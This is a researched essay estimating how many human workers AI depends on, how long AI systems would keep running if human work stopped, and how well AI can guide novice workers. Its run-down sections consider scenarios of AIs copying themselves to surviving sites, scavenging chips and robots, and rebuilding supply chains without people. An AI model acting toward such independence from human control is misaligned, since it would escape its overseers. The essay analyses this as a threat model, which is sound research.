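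In power and mining, a small change in the share of workers attributed to AI changes the total by hundreds of thousands. The International Energy Agency estimated that the power sector employed about 20 million people in 2019, and that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If employment is proportional to electricity use, data centres would account for about 300,000 power workers, and AI for only part of that, though AI's consumption has grown since 2024. Mining employed roughly 21 million people in 2019, according to the International Labour Organization. There is no good estimate of AI's share, and each 1% of the mining workforce attributed to AI would add 210,000 people. Muldoon and colleagues report that Nvidia used 259 companies for its tantalum, tin and gold alone.

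| Layer | People | Share that serves AI | Attributed workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Thousands each | Nearly all | About 25,000, if five have 5,000 each |
| Data work | No reliable count | All | Perhaps 120,000 to 377,000 |
| Running data centres | 15 to 300 at a typical AI site | All, at AI-only sites | No worldwide total |
| TSMC | About 84,000 (2024) | About 15% by revenue | About 12,600 |
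| ASML | More than 44,000 (2025) | Not published | Unknown |
| Power | About 20 million (2019) | Under 1.5% (2024) | Under 300,000 |
| Mining | About 21 million (2019) | Unknown | 210,000 for each 1% |

The entries with numbers add up to well under a million people. This total leaves out construction, memory, server assembly, chemicals, transport and most of ASML's 5,100 suppliers. Adding these one company at a time would take years, and it would be easy to count a contractor's staff twice.

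### Following the purchases

Input-output analysis avoids listing companies by tracking what whole industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s. In 1945, as Binder recounts, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The formula for workers is

workers = e(I − A)⁻¹d

Here d lists what AI's final buyers purchase from each industry in a year, and A shows the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of its output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and e lists the workers each industry employs per million dollars of output. Multiplying d by (I − A)⁻¹ gives the total production needed for those purchases, including the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

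An invented economy with two industries is small enough to calculate by hand. One makes equipment, and the other supplies energy and materials. Table A looks like this:

| Input | Per dollar of equipment | Per dollar of energy and materials |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Energy and materials | $0.40 | $0.20 |

AI companies buy $90 million of equipment and $30 million of energy and materials. The equipment industry employs four people per million dollars of output, and the energy and materials industry employs two. Counting only the direct purchases gives 90 × 4 + 30 × 2 = 420 workers.

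To produce those goods, the two industries use $21 million of equipment (0.20 × 90 + 0.10 × 30) and $42 million of energy and materials (0.40 × 90 + 0.20 × 30). Making those inputs takes another $8.4 million and $16.8 million, and each later round is 40% of the one before. Together, the rounds add $35 million of equipment and $70 million of energy and materials, bringing total output to $125 million and $100 million. Producing it all takes 125 × 4 + 100 × 2 = 700 workers. Suppliers account for 280 of them.

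The same answer comes from solving two equations, where x is the output of equipment and y the output of energy and materials:

x = 0.20x + 0.10y + 90

y = 0.40x + 0.20y + 30

The basic formula leaves out the people who replace worn-out machinery. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* separates the inputs an industry uses up from the equipment it installs or replaces, and table A contains only the former. The table therefore includes the electricity for a lithography machine but not the machine itself. Suppose that in the invented economy, making a dollar of equipment also wears out 10 cents' worth of machinery. The first entry in the table then rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which increases the total from 700 workers to about 796. The higher figure is the relevant one for a system that has to last for years.

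Real tables have other weaknesses. The latest detailed American set covers 2017, before the AI boom, and groups AI accelerators with the chips in washing machines under one semiconductor industry. American tables are also a poor fit for AI's supply chain because, as Carpinelli and colleagues found, a large share of AI hardware comes from abroad. Ignoring imports would leave out the workers in Taiwan, and treating imported chips as American-made would use the wrong number of workers per dollar. The calculation needs tables that link countries, with each country's own employment figures.

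### A rough check against Cotra's guess

The largest technology companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous website. If every million dollars paid for eight jobs across the supply chain, that spending would support 5.8 million jobs.

The figure of eight people per million dollars is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The US economy employs a little over five people per million dollars of annual output, while the world economy employs about 30. Those ratios would give about 4 million and 22 million jobs. The true ratio for AI is probably closer to the US one, because much of the money goes to well-paid engineers and to chip companies with high profit margins. Mines in poor countries employ far more people per dollar, but little of the money reaches them.

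The estimate of 5.8 million attributed workers is far below Cotra's tens of millions, but they could both be right. The estimate counts shared workers as fractions, so the power station contributes two people rather than 100. If AI spending funded a tenth of the work at its average supplier, the 5.8 million attributed jobs would be spread across workplaces with 58 million employees. The estimate also omits the running costs of AI companies and spending by smaller firms. It barely includes the roads, ports and grids that earlier generations paid for, although AI could not run for long without the people who maintain them.

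The check also has errors in the other direction. Most of the $725 billion pays for growth, which a fixed AI population could do without. By the DCGeeks ratio, the whole sum would create only about 22,000 lasting jobs inside data centres. The check makes an attributed workforce of several million plausible, but it shows very little about the minimum workforce, which depends on how few people could do the work rather than how many are now paid to do it.

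### Hard choices about the minimum workforce

Technicians need food, housing and medical care, and the people who provide these have needs of their own. If every 100 workers required 30 others to support them, those 30 would require nine more, the nine would require about three, and so on, for a total of about 143 including the original 100. If every 100 workers required 60 others, the total would be 250. Input-output analysis can include these people by treating households as another industry, which sells labour and buys food and shelter.

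It is reasonable to leave the people who produce the technicians' food out of the attributed workforce, because the technicians would need to eat regardless of who employed them. A minimum workforce that has to last more than a few months must include these food producers, or at least assume a stock of food. It need not include everyone a developer would describe as supporting a site. For example, the 2,100 indirect jobs promised for the Western Downs project include jobs for cleaners and gardeners, but chips can run for a long time without anyone tending the grounds.

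Some places, like Lee's mine in Chile, need a person on site even if robots do 99% of the work. If problems could arise at any time and could not wait, the mine would need someone there for all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours each, that takes more than four people, or about five with holidays and illness. One per cent of a week is less than two hours, so a count based on the average workload would include only a small fraction of one worker.

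How much this adds to the minimum workforce depends on the number of sites. The 394 locations on Globaia's map are only a sample of the supply chain, and five people at each would come to just under 2,000, within the thousands that Cotra suggested. Five people at one site for each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers would come to 25,500, not counting the suppliers' own suppliers. Travelling crews could reduce the number wherever a breakdown can wait a day or two. On these rough figures, the need for someone on site makes a workforce of a few thousand unlikely, but it doesn't by itself raise the minimum to the tens of millions that Lee first suggested.

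Other sites cannot shrink in proportion to AI's needs. In *Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng writes that a chip factory makes money above 80% of capacity, breaks even at around 70% and becomes unsustainable below 50 to 60%. Chemical plants and container ships also have minimum loads. Suppose a chemical plant employs 200 people and sells 2% of its output to AI chip makers. Its attributed workforce is four, but if the plant can't operate with fewer than 120 people, its minimum workforce is 120, even if it throws most of the product away.

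The limits for chip factories are partly commercial, and a government or an AI that needed the chips could run a factory at a loss. The chemical plant's limit might be physical, since some processes stop working when the flow is too low. An estimate of the minimum workforce should use the physical limit and allow for redesign, because engineers could build a smaller plant given enough time. It should also account for whether the AI population could manage with worse equipment. Chipmakers were producing AI chips before they had EUV machines, so an AI population that accepted running more slowly might not need the machines or the people who service them.

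### Closure and the last few per cent

Engineers who design self-replicating factories use a related measure called closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a productive system can supply. In NASA's summer 1980 study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, one team designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. The team asked whether the factory could make all its parts from lunar soil, generate all its power and control all its processes.

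Earlier work on space manufacturing had suggested that 90 to 96% of the material could come from local sources, and the rest would have to come from Earth. Engineers called these imports "vitamin parts" because the factory would need them in small amounts and could not make them. The parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

At 90% closure, each tonne of imports is enough for 10 tonnes of factory, at 96% for 25 tonnes, and at 99% for 100. These are large savings on rocket launches, and the last few per cent bring the largest gains. But if the shipments stop, neither a 90% factory nor a 99% factory can finish a copy of itself without a stockpile of imports, although the 99% factory needs a smaller one.

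Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, and Ralph Merkle surveyed the field in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Their examples range from complete factories to simple blocks that join up with other ready-made blocks. A device can copy itself by snapping together two purchased halves, but whoever made the halves did nearly all the work. A closure figure therefore means little without a description of what the system receives from outside.

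What the percentage measures also matters. Mass is a sensible unit for a lunar factory because launches are expensive, and electronics are convenient to import because they are light. For AI, electronics are the main product and among the hardest things to make. A system that supplied 96% of its own mass in steel, concrete and copper could still lack almost all the skilled work that goes into a chip. For counting people, the better measure is the share of working hours that machines can cover, along with a list of the jobs they can't do at all.

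Even if that list were short, it could still halt production. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process steps in chip production and as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. A system that could make 499 of the 500 would have 99.8% closure by that measure, but it could not make those chips once its stock of the last chemical ran out. *The Machine Behind AI* gives its highest risk scores to Zeiss and Trumpf, two German companies that each make components for ASML's EUV machines that no other firm can make. It also points out that the three companies that make the fast memory in AI chips all depend on the same packaging from TSMC, so having three suppliers is less safe than it looks.

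The missing items also tend to be the hardest ones. Companies automate repetitive, predictable work first, so the remaining work is likely to be irregular, delicate or too rare to be worth a machine. Going from 95% to 99% may take longer than going from 50% to 95%, so a forecaster who extends the earlier trend may expect full closure too soon. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the design so it no longer needs the missing part.

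### A task list for the physical stack

Finding the jobs that machines can't do requires an inventory of tasks, and researchers have begun one for AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O*NET, an American database that describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 jobs. O*NET is too coarse for this purpose. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

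Epoch AI instead lists more than 60 tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* gives these as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI splits a task in two if its parts seem likely to be automated at very different times. It then rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates.

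The scale would also suit physical work. The right-hand column below illustrates how it might apply to replacing a failed part in a server.

| Rating | Epoch AI's meaning | Replacing a failed server part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | A technician finds and replaces the part unaided |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient | The technician looks up an error code with a chatbot |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person mostly drives | Software identifies the part that has probably failed |
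| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction | A robot removes the part while the technician guides it |
| 4 | AI does most of the task, and a person supervises and approves | A robot makes the swap while the technician watches |
| 5 | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | A robot fetches the spare, fits it and tests the server |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and wants corrections from people who do the work. It also warns that future AI might make progress by a different route, which a list of today's tasks would miss. Some tasks could disappear. For instance, AIs may not need to write memos summarising their results if they have other ways to communicate with one another. Physical tasks are probably less likely to disappear, since worn-out parts would still need replacing, but a new design might use parts that last longer.

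*The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a broad start on the physical layers. It uses O*NET to break down the work in an economy devoted to reproducing its own machines, weighting each task by the number of people who do it. More than half the work would be unnecessary or could be done remotely from a desk. Another 6% is operating vehicles and other machines, 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things, and the remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. Half of that manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is in maintenance and repair.

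These shares describe an economy heavy in construction and machinery, so they can't be applied directly to the people today's AI depends on. The categories are also far too broad to reveal a missing specialist. "Maintenance" would include both someone who changes an air filter and the ASML engineer who diagnoses a faulty wafer stage. A useful inventory would list individual tasks at each kind of site, perhaps starting with TSMC, since Cotra asked how physically automated it is. Each entry would need a rating, the number of people who do the task, the number of places where someone must be present, and how long production could continue if nobody did it.

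Those extra columns matter because an average rating can hide a low score on an essential task. If machines scored 5 on 59 of 60 tasks in a chip factory and 0 on the last, their average would be 4.9, even if the factory could not run without that task.

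## Estimating how long AI would keep running if people stopped working

A second measure of AI's dependence on people is run-down time, or how long AI systems would keep working after all human work stopped. The longer it is, the more time AIs would have to learn the jobs people used to do.

An estimate has to specify how much computing must remain, because a few data centres could keep going for years after the rest had stopped. It also has to specify whether the AIs may take over the work that people leave. The answer then depends on the first essential failure that the AIs can't repair. For example, if the power goes off on the second day and they can't restore it, AI stops running then, even if the chips would have lasted 20 years.

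### Power stations and the grid

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power stations would run without staff. A power engineer wrote it under the name SDStaff Una for The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, some time after the August 2003 blackout. The estimate draws on months spent in control rooms and on conversations with plant operators.

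| Plant | With nobody at the controls | Fuel supply if operators stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | Pipelines keep their pressure for 1–3 days | Little or none stored on site |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Unlimited with normal rainfall |

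Coal plants are hard to leave unattended because their bunkers hold only about 8 to 24 hours of coal, and somebody has to push more onto the conveyor with a bulldozer. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Gas turbines are easier to leave alone. At one plant where Una worked, operators did little for three days at a time except lower the output at night and raise it in the morning.

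The grid would probably fail before most power plants did. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and no power in most of the United States and Canada within 24 hours. In the August 2003 blackout, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were trying to prevent it. The operators saved parts of the network, including an area of western New York that kept nearly 6,000 megawatts running and later helped restart the rest. On an unattended grid, nobody would have isolated that area in time.

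These are informed guesses, and they are old. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote and supplies far less now. It is unclear whether this change would make the grid last longer, because gas plants need less attention than coal plants but depend on pipelines.

The Covid-19 pandemic partly tested how the electricity grid runs with fewer people on site. PJM manages the transmission lines that serve 13 American states and Washington, DC. According to Electricity Forum's *America’s Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus*, about 80% of its 750 employees worked from home, but PJM kept a skeleton crew in its control centres at all times. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that power plants differed over which staff were essential, but all included their operators. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* reports that grid operators feared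 plants, substations and power lines could become damaged or inoperable if too many essential workers fell ill. PJM's employees at home were still working, so their absence from the office is weak evidence about an unattended grid, but it suggests that an AI with access to the same systems could do much of their work.

Una's estimate for a slower disaster suggests roughly how much that would help. With enough warning, operators could divide the grid into islands, cut off customers and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. AIs could try the same things, and with everyone dead they could cut off nearly all the customers. Fuel would then be the main limit, so some power might last for months or longer instead of a day.

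However, software cannot drive an ordinary bulldozer or put a fallen power line back up. CIGRE's *Rethinking power grid resilience* warned during the pandemic that supply problems could disrupt refuelling and maintenance, and that restrictions would make it harder to respond to extreme weather. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that AIs without enough robots could build them quickly enough to maintain the grid.

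Run-down time also depends on the site. Abilene's planned gas plant could supply less than half of the 824 megawatts that the data centre's computers draw, and only while the pipeline held its pressure. A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam could run for much longer. If AIs could copy themselves there before the network failed, the AI population would last as long as the best-supplied site, though far fewer copies would fit there.

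### How fast chips fail

Cooling would stop soon after the power did, and overheated chips normally shut themselves down. If AIs kept both going, their computing capacity would still shrink as chips failed. With no replacements and a constant failure rate, the share that survives is

surviving share = (1 − f)^t

where f is the fraction that fails each year and t is the number of years.

One published value for f is 9%, from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. It is based on Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 H100 chips. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned interruptions and faults in their memory caused 72. These 220 faults are equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing in a year. At that rate, half the chips would fail in a little over seven years.

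That calculation is far too pessimistic because it treats every interruption as a dead chip. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. A study of a 256-GPU system found that this resolved 73%. Many of the remaining failures don't require a new chip either. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records ten failures with GPU error codes among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 55 days. Counting each as a dead chip would give a failure rate of 13% a year, but Nvidia prescribes restarting the software for two of them and resetting the GPU or rebooting the server for the other eight.

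Software can handle many failures without people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large system in which 89 of 99 recorded failures resolved automatically. But several power events made that project's entire fleet of computers unusable.

Newer figures from Meta give a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPUs and their memory caused about 32% of the interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 3.3 faults per 100 GPUs per year. Adding every fault in the "PCIe devices" category, which includes some GPU faults and many disk faults, would raise the figure to 5.2. These numbers probably overstate how many chips died, because one bad machine can cause several interruptions. For example, Meta traced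 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

The best evidence on old chips comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Cao and colleagues built a system from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a GPU model released in 2018, and ran it for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset or restart, and the other eight required new hardware. *DumpsterCluster* reports this as a device failure rate of 6.25%, but only one of the eight was a GPU failure, so the rate for the AI chips themselves was 0.8%. That rate applies to chips that had passed a stress test beforehand. It is also imprecise because it is based on a single failure, and a true rate of 4% would be compatible with the result.

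| Evidence | Yearly rate | Share left after 10 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, replaced GPUs | 0.8% | 92% | 88 years |
| Salpekar and colleagues, GPU faults | 3.3% | 71% | 21 years |
| Llama 3, GPU faults | 9% | 39% | 7 years |

The middle row is the most reasonable replacement for the 9% figure, because it is recent and comes from a large system doing AI work. Older data give a similar result. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer, over nearly seven years, and counts 4,220 first failures of two kinds. If every chip had been in service for seven years, the failure rate would be about 3.5% a year. The true rate was higher if many chips served for less time, but some failures were memory errors, which may not have destroyed the chip.

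Titan's chips also lasted longer where the cooling was better. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that, in the lowest section of the cabinets, over 90% of the chips nearest the cold air survived for six years, compared with just over 60% of those at the top of the section. That is a yearly loss of less than 2% for the cooler chips and about 8% for the others, so AIs could run for years longer by keeping their chips cool.

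None of these rates is likely to stay constant for decades. Tom's Hardware expects failures to become more common as chips age, so the 88 years calculated in the table is not a realistic lifespan. Still, chips can outlast the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives as their working life. Goedecke notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Companies often retire working chips because new ones do more with the same electricity, but AIs that could no longer get new chips would have good reason to keep the old ones.

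The rest of the server may fail sooner. Five of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues had to replace were ordinary processors. If both processor sockets in each of their 16 servers were in use, about 16% of the processors failed within a year, and at that rate half would fail in four years. Disks caused 4.4% of the interruptions in Meta's job, and a growing number of these were due to a firmware bug. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, whose AI systems had hardware failures at a rate of 2–5% a month. Many of these failures needed repair by the supplier. IBM's figure covers more than GPUs and includes hardware that could return to service only if somebody fixed it.

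Spare parts would postpone the decline. Cao and colleagues keep 10% more GPUs than they need. With losses of 3.3% a year, a reserve of that size would maintain full capacity for about three years, as long as a robot could install the spares.

### Living on scavenged parts

In a 2025 discussion under one of his essays, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a capable AI could scavenge to keep running for far longer than the weeks or months a critic had predicted. The critic had objected that chips, robots and solar cells all depend on human industry and would stop working without it.

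Byrnes asked the critic to suppose that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can copy itself. The robots can also repair one another and build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes saw no reason this setup had to fail within months, since solar panels last about 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades.

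The critic replied that power stations would break down and the grid would collapse within days, so any chips would lose power within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with batteries and wires. The critic, who had missed that the AI was off the grid, then conceded and agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

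The concession was reasonable. National Geographic likewise reports that a well-designed small grid with solar or wind power, batteries and automatic controls could run with little human help. But one panel per chip is too few. Abilene uses about 800 watts per H100-equivalent of computing. A 400-watt panel that averages a fifth of its maximum output over 24 hours supplies 80 watts, so each H100 would need about ten panels, as well as batteries. These figures are illustrative. There are a great many panels to salvage, and Byrnes expected chips to run short first.

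The premise that an AI this capable would fit on one chip is harder to accept. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI, more like the human brain, to need only about as much hardware as a gaming computer. Today's models need much more. Cao and colleagues could not fit even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a single V100. Their 128 chips together ran it at about 4% of the speed of eight B200s and used roughly 40 times as much electricity for the same amount of text. If each copy of an AI needed 100 scavenged chips, 100 million chips would support a million copies, and the robots would also have to connect the chips.

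The robots also have to be good enough to maintain their own numbers. Byrnes noted that cheap, remotely operated robots built by students can already vacuum and cook a meal. Another participant suspected that each generation built from salvage would be less reliable and less precise than the last, while the work wore out the original robots. If the average robot breaks before it has built or repaired one other, the population shrinks however clever the AI is. Starting with thousands of factory-made robots would give the AIs more time to solve this problem but wouldn't remove it.

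Even if all of this worked, the AIs would only be using up what people had left behind. The number of copies might grow quickly at first as robots connected more chips, which could look like self-sufficiency, but the total stock of chips would be shrinking. Suppose 100 million usable chips remained and restarting chipmaking took 30 years, in line with Lee's guess of decades. At a loss of 3.3% a year, about 37 million would still work by then, but at 9% only 6 million would.

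Byrnes accepts that running a semiconductor supply chain would take a long time, but he expects the AIs to find a simpler one than ours. For instance, they could draw circuits with beams of electrons instead of using EUV machines. Byrnes says the electron-beam equipment is far easier to build, but so slow that he imagines filling square-kilometre warehouses with it. AIs without competitors or deadlines might still choose this method, although no company would use it for mass production.

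If he is right, AIs could meet Cotra's definition long before anyone had automated a chip factory, because they could start with a few robots and enough of what people left behind. The gap she expects between capable AI and self-sufficient AI would almost disappear. But if he is wrong about chipmaking, the same AIs might survive for decades but would never meet her requirement for continued growth.

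## Measuring how well AI can direct workers

AI-directed labour is physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions and need little expertise of their own. For example, a worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while the AI watches the job and tells them which bolt to loosen next. The AI supplies only the knowledge, whereas an AI running on scavenged parts would also have to supply the robots.

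How well AI can direct workers is a useful proxy for self-sufficiency because it separates dependence on experts from dependence on physical labour. An AI that could guide newcomers through repairing a lithography machine would still need a person to do the work, but not one of the few people who know those machines. *The industrial explosion* imagines workers carrying phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI advise each of them in real time, use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate many people on one project. Most workers already own phones, so the practice could spread faster than robots, although regulation and people's dislike of constant instructions might slow it down.

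### The share of the expert gap closed

To measure how well AI directs people, a researcher needs scores for newcomers with AI guidance, newcomers without it, and experts, all doing the same job. The measure is

share of the expert gap closed = (guided novices − unguided novices) ÷ (experts − unguided novices)

A result of 0% means guidance makes no difference, and 100% means guided novices do as well as experts. The result is negative if guidance makes novices do worse.

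A small study of heart ultrasound provides all three scores. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, asked 14 novices and 10 trainee doctors with more experience to capture a standard view of the heart. The novices had 20 minutes of teaching. Everyone scanned three volunteers with and without AI software that labelled parts of the heart, graded the image and suggested hand movements. Three doctors judged the recordings without knowing which had involved AI.

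| Quality check | Novices alone | Novices with AI | Experienced users alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct imaging plane | 17% | 26% | 37% | 45% |
| Proper probe placement | 39% | 43% | 73% | 12% |
| All essential structures visible | 59% | 57% | 67% | −25% |

For the imaging plane, the calculation is (26 − 17) ÷ (37 − 17) = 45%. This is based on novices getting about 11 of 42 recordings right with AI and 7 of 41 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the differences in the novices' image quality was statistically significant. The novices also took longer with AI, a median of 136 seconds compared with 75.

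The result also depends on whether the experts used as the benchmark have AI. AI helped the experienced users more than the novices, raising the experienced users' success with the imaging plane from 37% to 60%. Measured against experts with AI, the novices closed only 21% of the gap. Unaided experts are the right benchmark for judging whether AI could replace today's specialists, while aided experts show how much a specialist would still add once everyone had AI.

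The result can also depend on whether the researcher scores single steps or whole jobs. Suppose a repair has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. Unguided newcomers get each step right 90% of the time, guided newcomers 99% and experts 99.9%. Guidance therefore closes 91% of the gap between unguided newcomers and experts when the researcher scores each step. But experts would complete the whole repair about 90% of the time, guided newcomers 37% and unguided newcomers almost never, so guidance closes only 40% of the gap in completed repairs. The whole job is the better unit for a machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a careful trial would also record the damage each failure caused.

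### The trial with laboratory novices

The largest randomised trial of AI help in a physical laboratory found no clear benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group.

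The trial had no expert group. Assuming experts would always succeed, AI closed about −1.5% of the gap to expert performance, or roughly none of it. That estimate is very imprecise because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues found signs that the AI group got further through the work, and their best estimate is a modest benefit.

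The result surprised people who had followed AI's test scores. A co-author of the trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that by early 2025, AI systems had begun to outperform biology experts on written tests in the experts' own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI could beat experts on biology tasks done entirely at a computer, which would put the share of the gap closed above 100%. The contrast suggests but does not prove that the physical part of the work made the difference, and that AI can't pass on hands-on skill.

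The trial doesn't establish that, because a novice who follows bad instructions perfectly will still fail. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reviewed the participants' conversations in November 2026 and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial used models from the summer of 2025 or earlier, so even the newest are more than a year old and several generations behind. Nobody seems to have repeated it with current models.

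The participants also had to notice a problem, decide to ask about it and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. They could upload photographs, but the AI wasn't watching them work. A beginner may not know that anything has gone wrong, so a system that watches and interrupts might help much more than one that waits for questions.

### Guidance that watches the work

Small trials of such systems have had better results. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), untrained people attempted physical tasks such as applying a tourniquet. They succeeded 70% of the time with AI guidance, 29% with paper instructions and 20% with no help. If experts always succeeded, the AI closed about 63% of the gap between unaided novices and experts, or 58% of the gap between novices with paper instructions and experts. The groups were probably tiny, since the exact figure for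 paper instructions, 28.57%, matches two successes in seven attempts.

People who had used the AI on their first attempt later succeeded 67% of the time without it. The guidance had evidently taught them something, so an AI might need to direct a worker closely only for the first few repetitions of a job. *WeldAR* (2026) has a good design for separating this learning from the immediate help that guidance gives. Each of its 24 novice welders used both video instruction and live headset guidance, and the researchers measured their welding with and without the live feedback.

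Heart ultrasound has the most evidence, and much of it is more favourable than the study by Lenning and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* describes a trial in which an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned the same 240 patients. Five cardiologists, who did not know who had made each scan, found no significant difference in what they could assess from the two sets. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reviews an earlier trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience also scanned 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of those scans good enough to answer basic questions about the heart's main pumping chamber.

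These trials don't show how well the same novices would have done alone, so they can't show how much of the gap the guidance closed. They also set a lower standard than full expertise, because a scan can be good enough to answer a few basic questions without being as informative as an expert's. However, *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field, cites newer randomised trials in which live guidance improved novices' speed or image quality. Guidance probably helps with this task, at least for people who have had more than 20 minutes of practice. Lenning and colleagues suspect that their novices lacked the hand skills to act on the software's suggestions.

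A second study, *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, tested abdominal scans and also found no immediate improvement. Its 14 novices and 10 experienced users may well be the same people as in the first study, because they come from the same medical school and have exactly the same mix of backgrounds, so it adds less evidence than it seems to.

The test most similar to chipmaking took place in a cleanroom at Harvard. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system tested, APEX, which is built around a headset that records the wearer's view, hand movements and eye movements. One AI agent plans the procedure, another describes the equipment and actions in view, and a third works out which step the wearer has reached. A fourth compares the wearer's actions with the plan,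 warns of mistakes and shows what to do next. For example, when a user set an etching machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds, APEX pointed out that the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds.

Novices with only the machine's manual often failed to finish the etching procedure, while novices using APEX performed about as well in their first session as an experienced user. In another test, which involved spreading a liquid film evenly over a spinning wafer, novices using APEX got the thickness right on the first attempt, while those using the manual failed. On these tasks, the share of the gap closed would be near 100%. However, that figure comes from very few people, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that developed the headset software.

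APEX also relied on human experts. Lin and colleagues recorded them performing the procedures and matched the recordings to each step, so APEX was partly passing on their knowledge. This still reduces dependence on experts, since one recording can guide many novices, even after the expert has retired. But the study doesn't show that an AI could direct a job that no expert had demonstrated.

The tasks were also easy by the standards of a commercial chip factory. University researchers load wafers and set timers by hand, while machines do most of that at a company like TSMC. Workers there spend more of their time on faults and repairs, which rarely follow a fixed list of steps.

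Guidance seems to help most when workers are new to a particular job, even if they know the trade. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 operating-room nurses assembled surgical instruments in a simulated operation, using either a paper manual or instructions projected into their view. The projected instructions helped nurses who had used the instrument sets fewer than four times. This is some evidence that an AI could use such guidance to move trained people between jobs at short notice, but weaker evidence that it could direct people who have never worked in a hospital.

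Workers may also object to being told what to do all day. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) mostly wanted AI to stay in the background during hands-on work and interrupt only for critical errors, and one did not want it to take away her chance to do the work herself. Beginners might mind this less than scientists, but an hour-long trial can't show whether they would accept such a job for years.

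### AI that hires and manages people

As AI improves, it can take over the parts of a job that are done on a computer, so the person has less to learn. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 contest between two teams of four Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. That team took about half as long as the other on the tasks that both completed.

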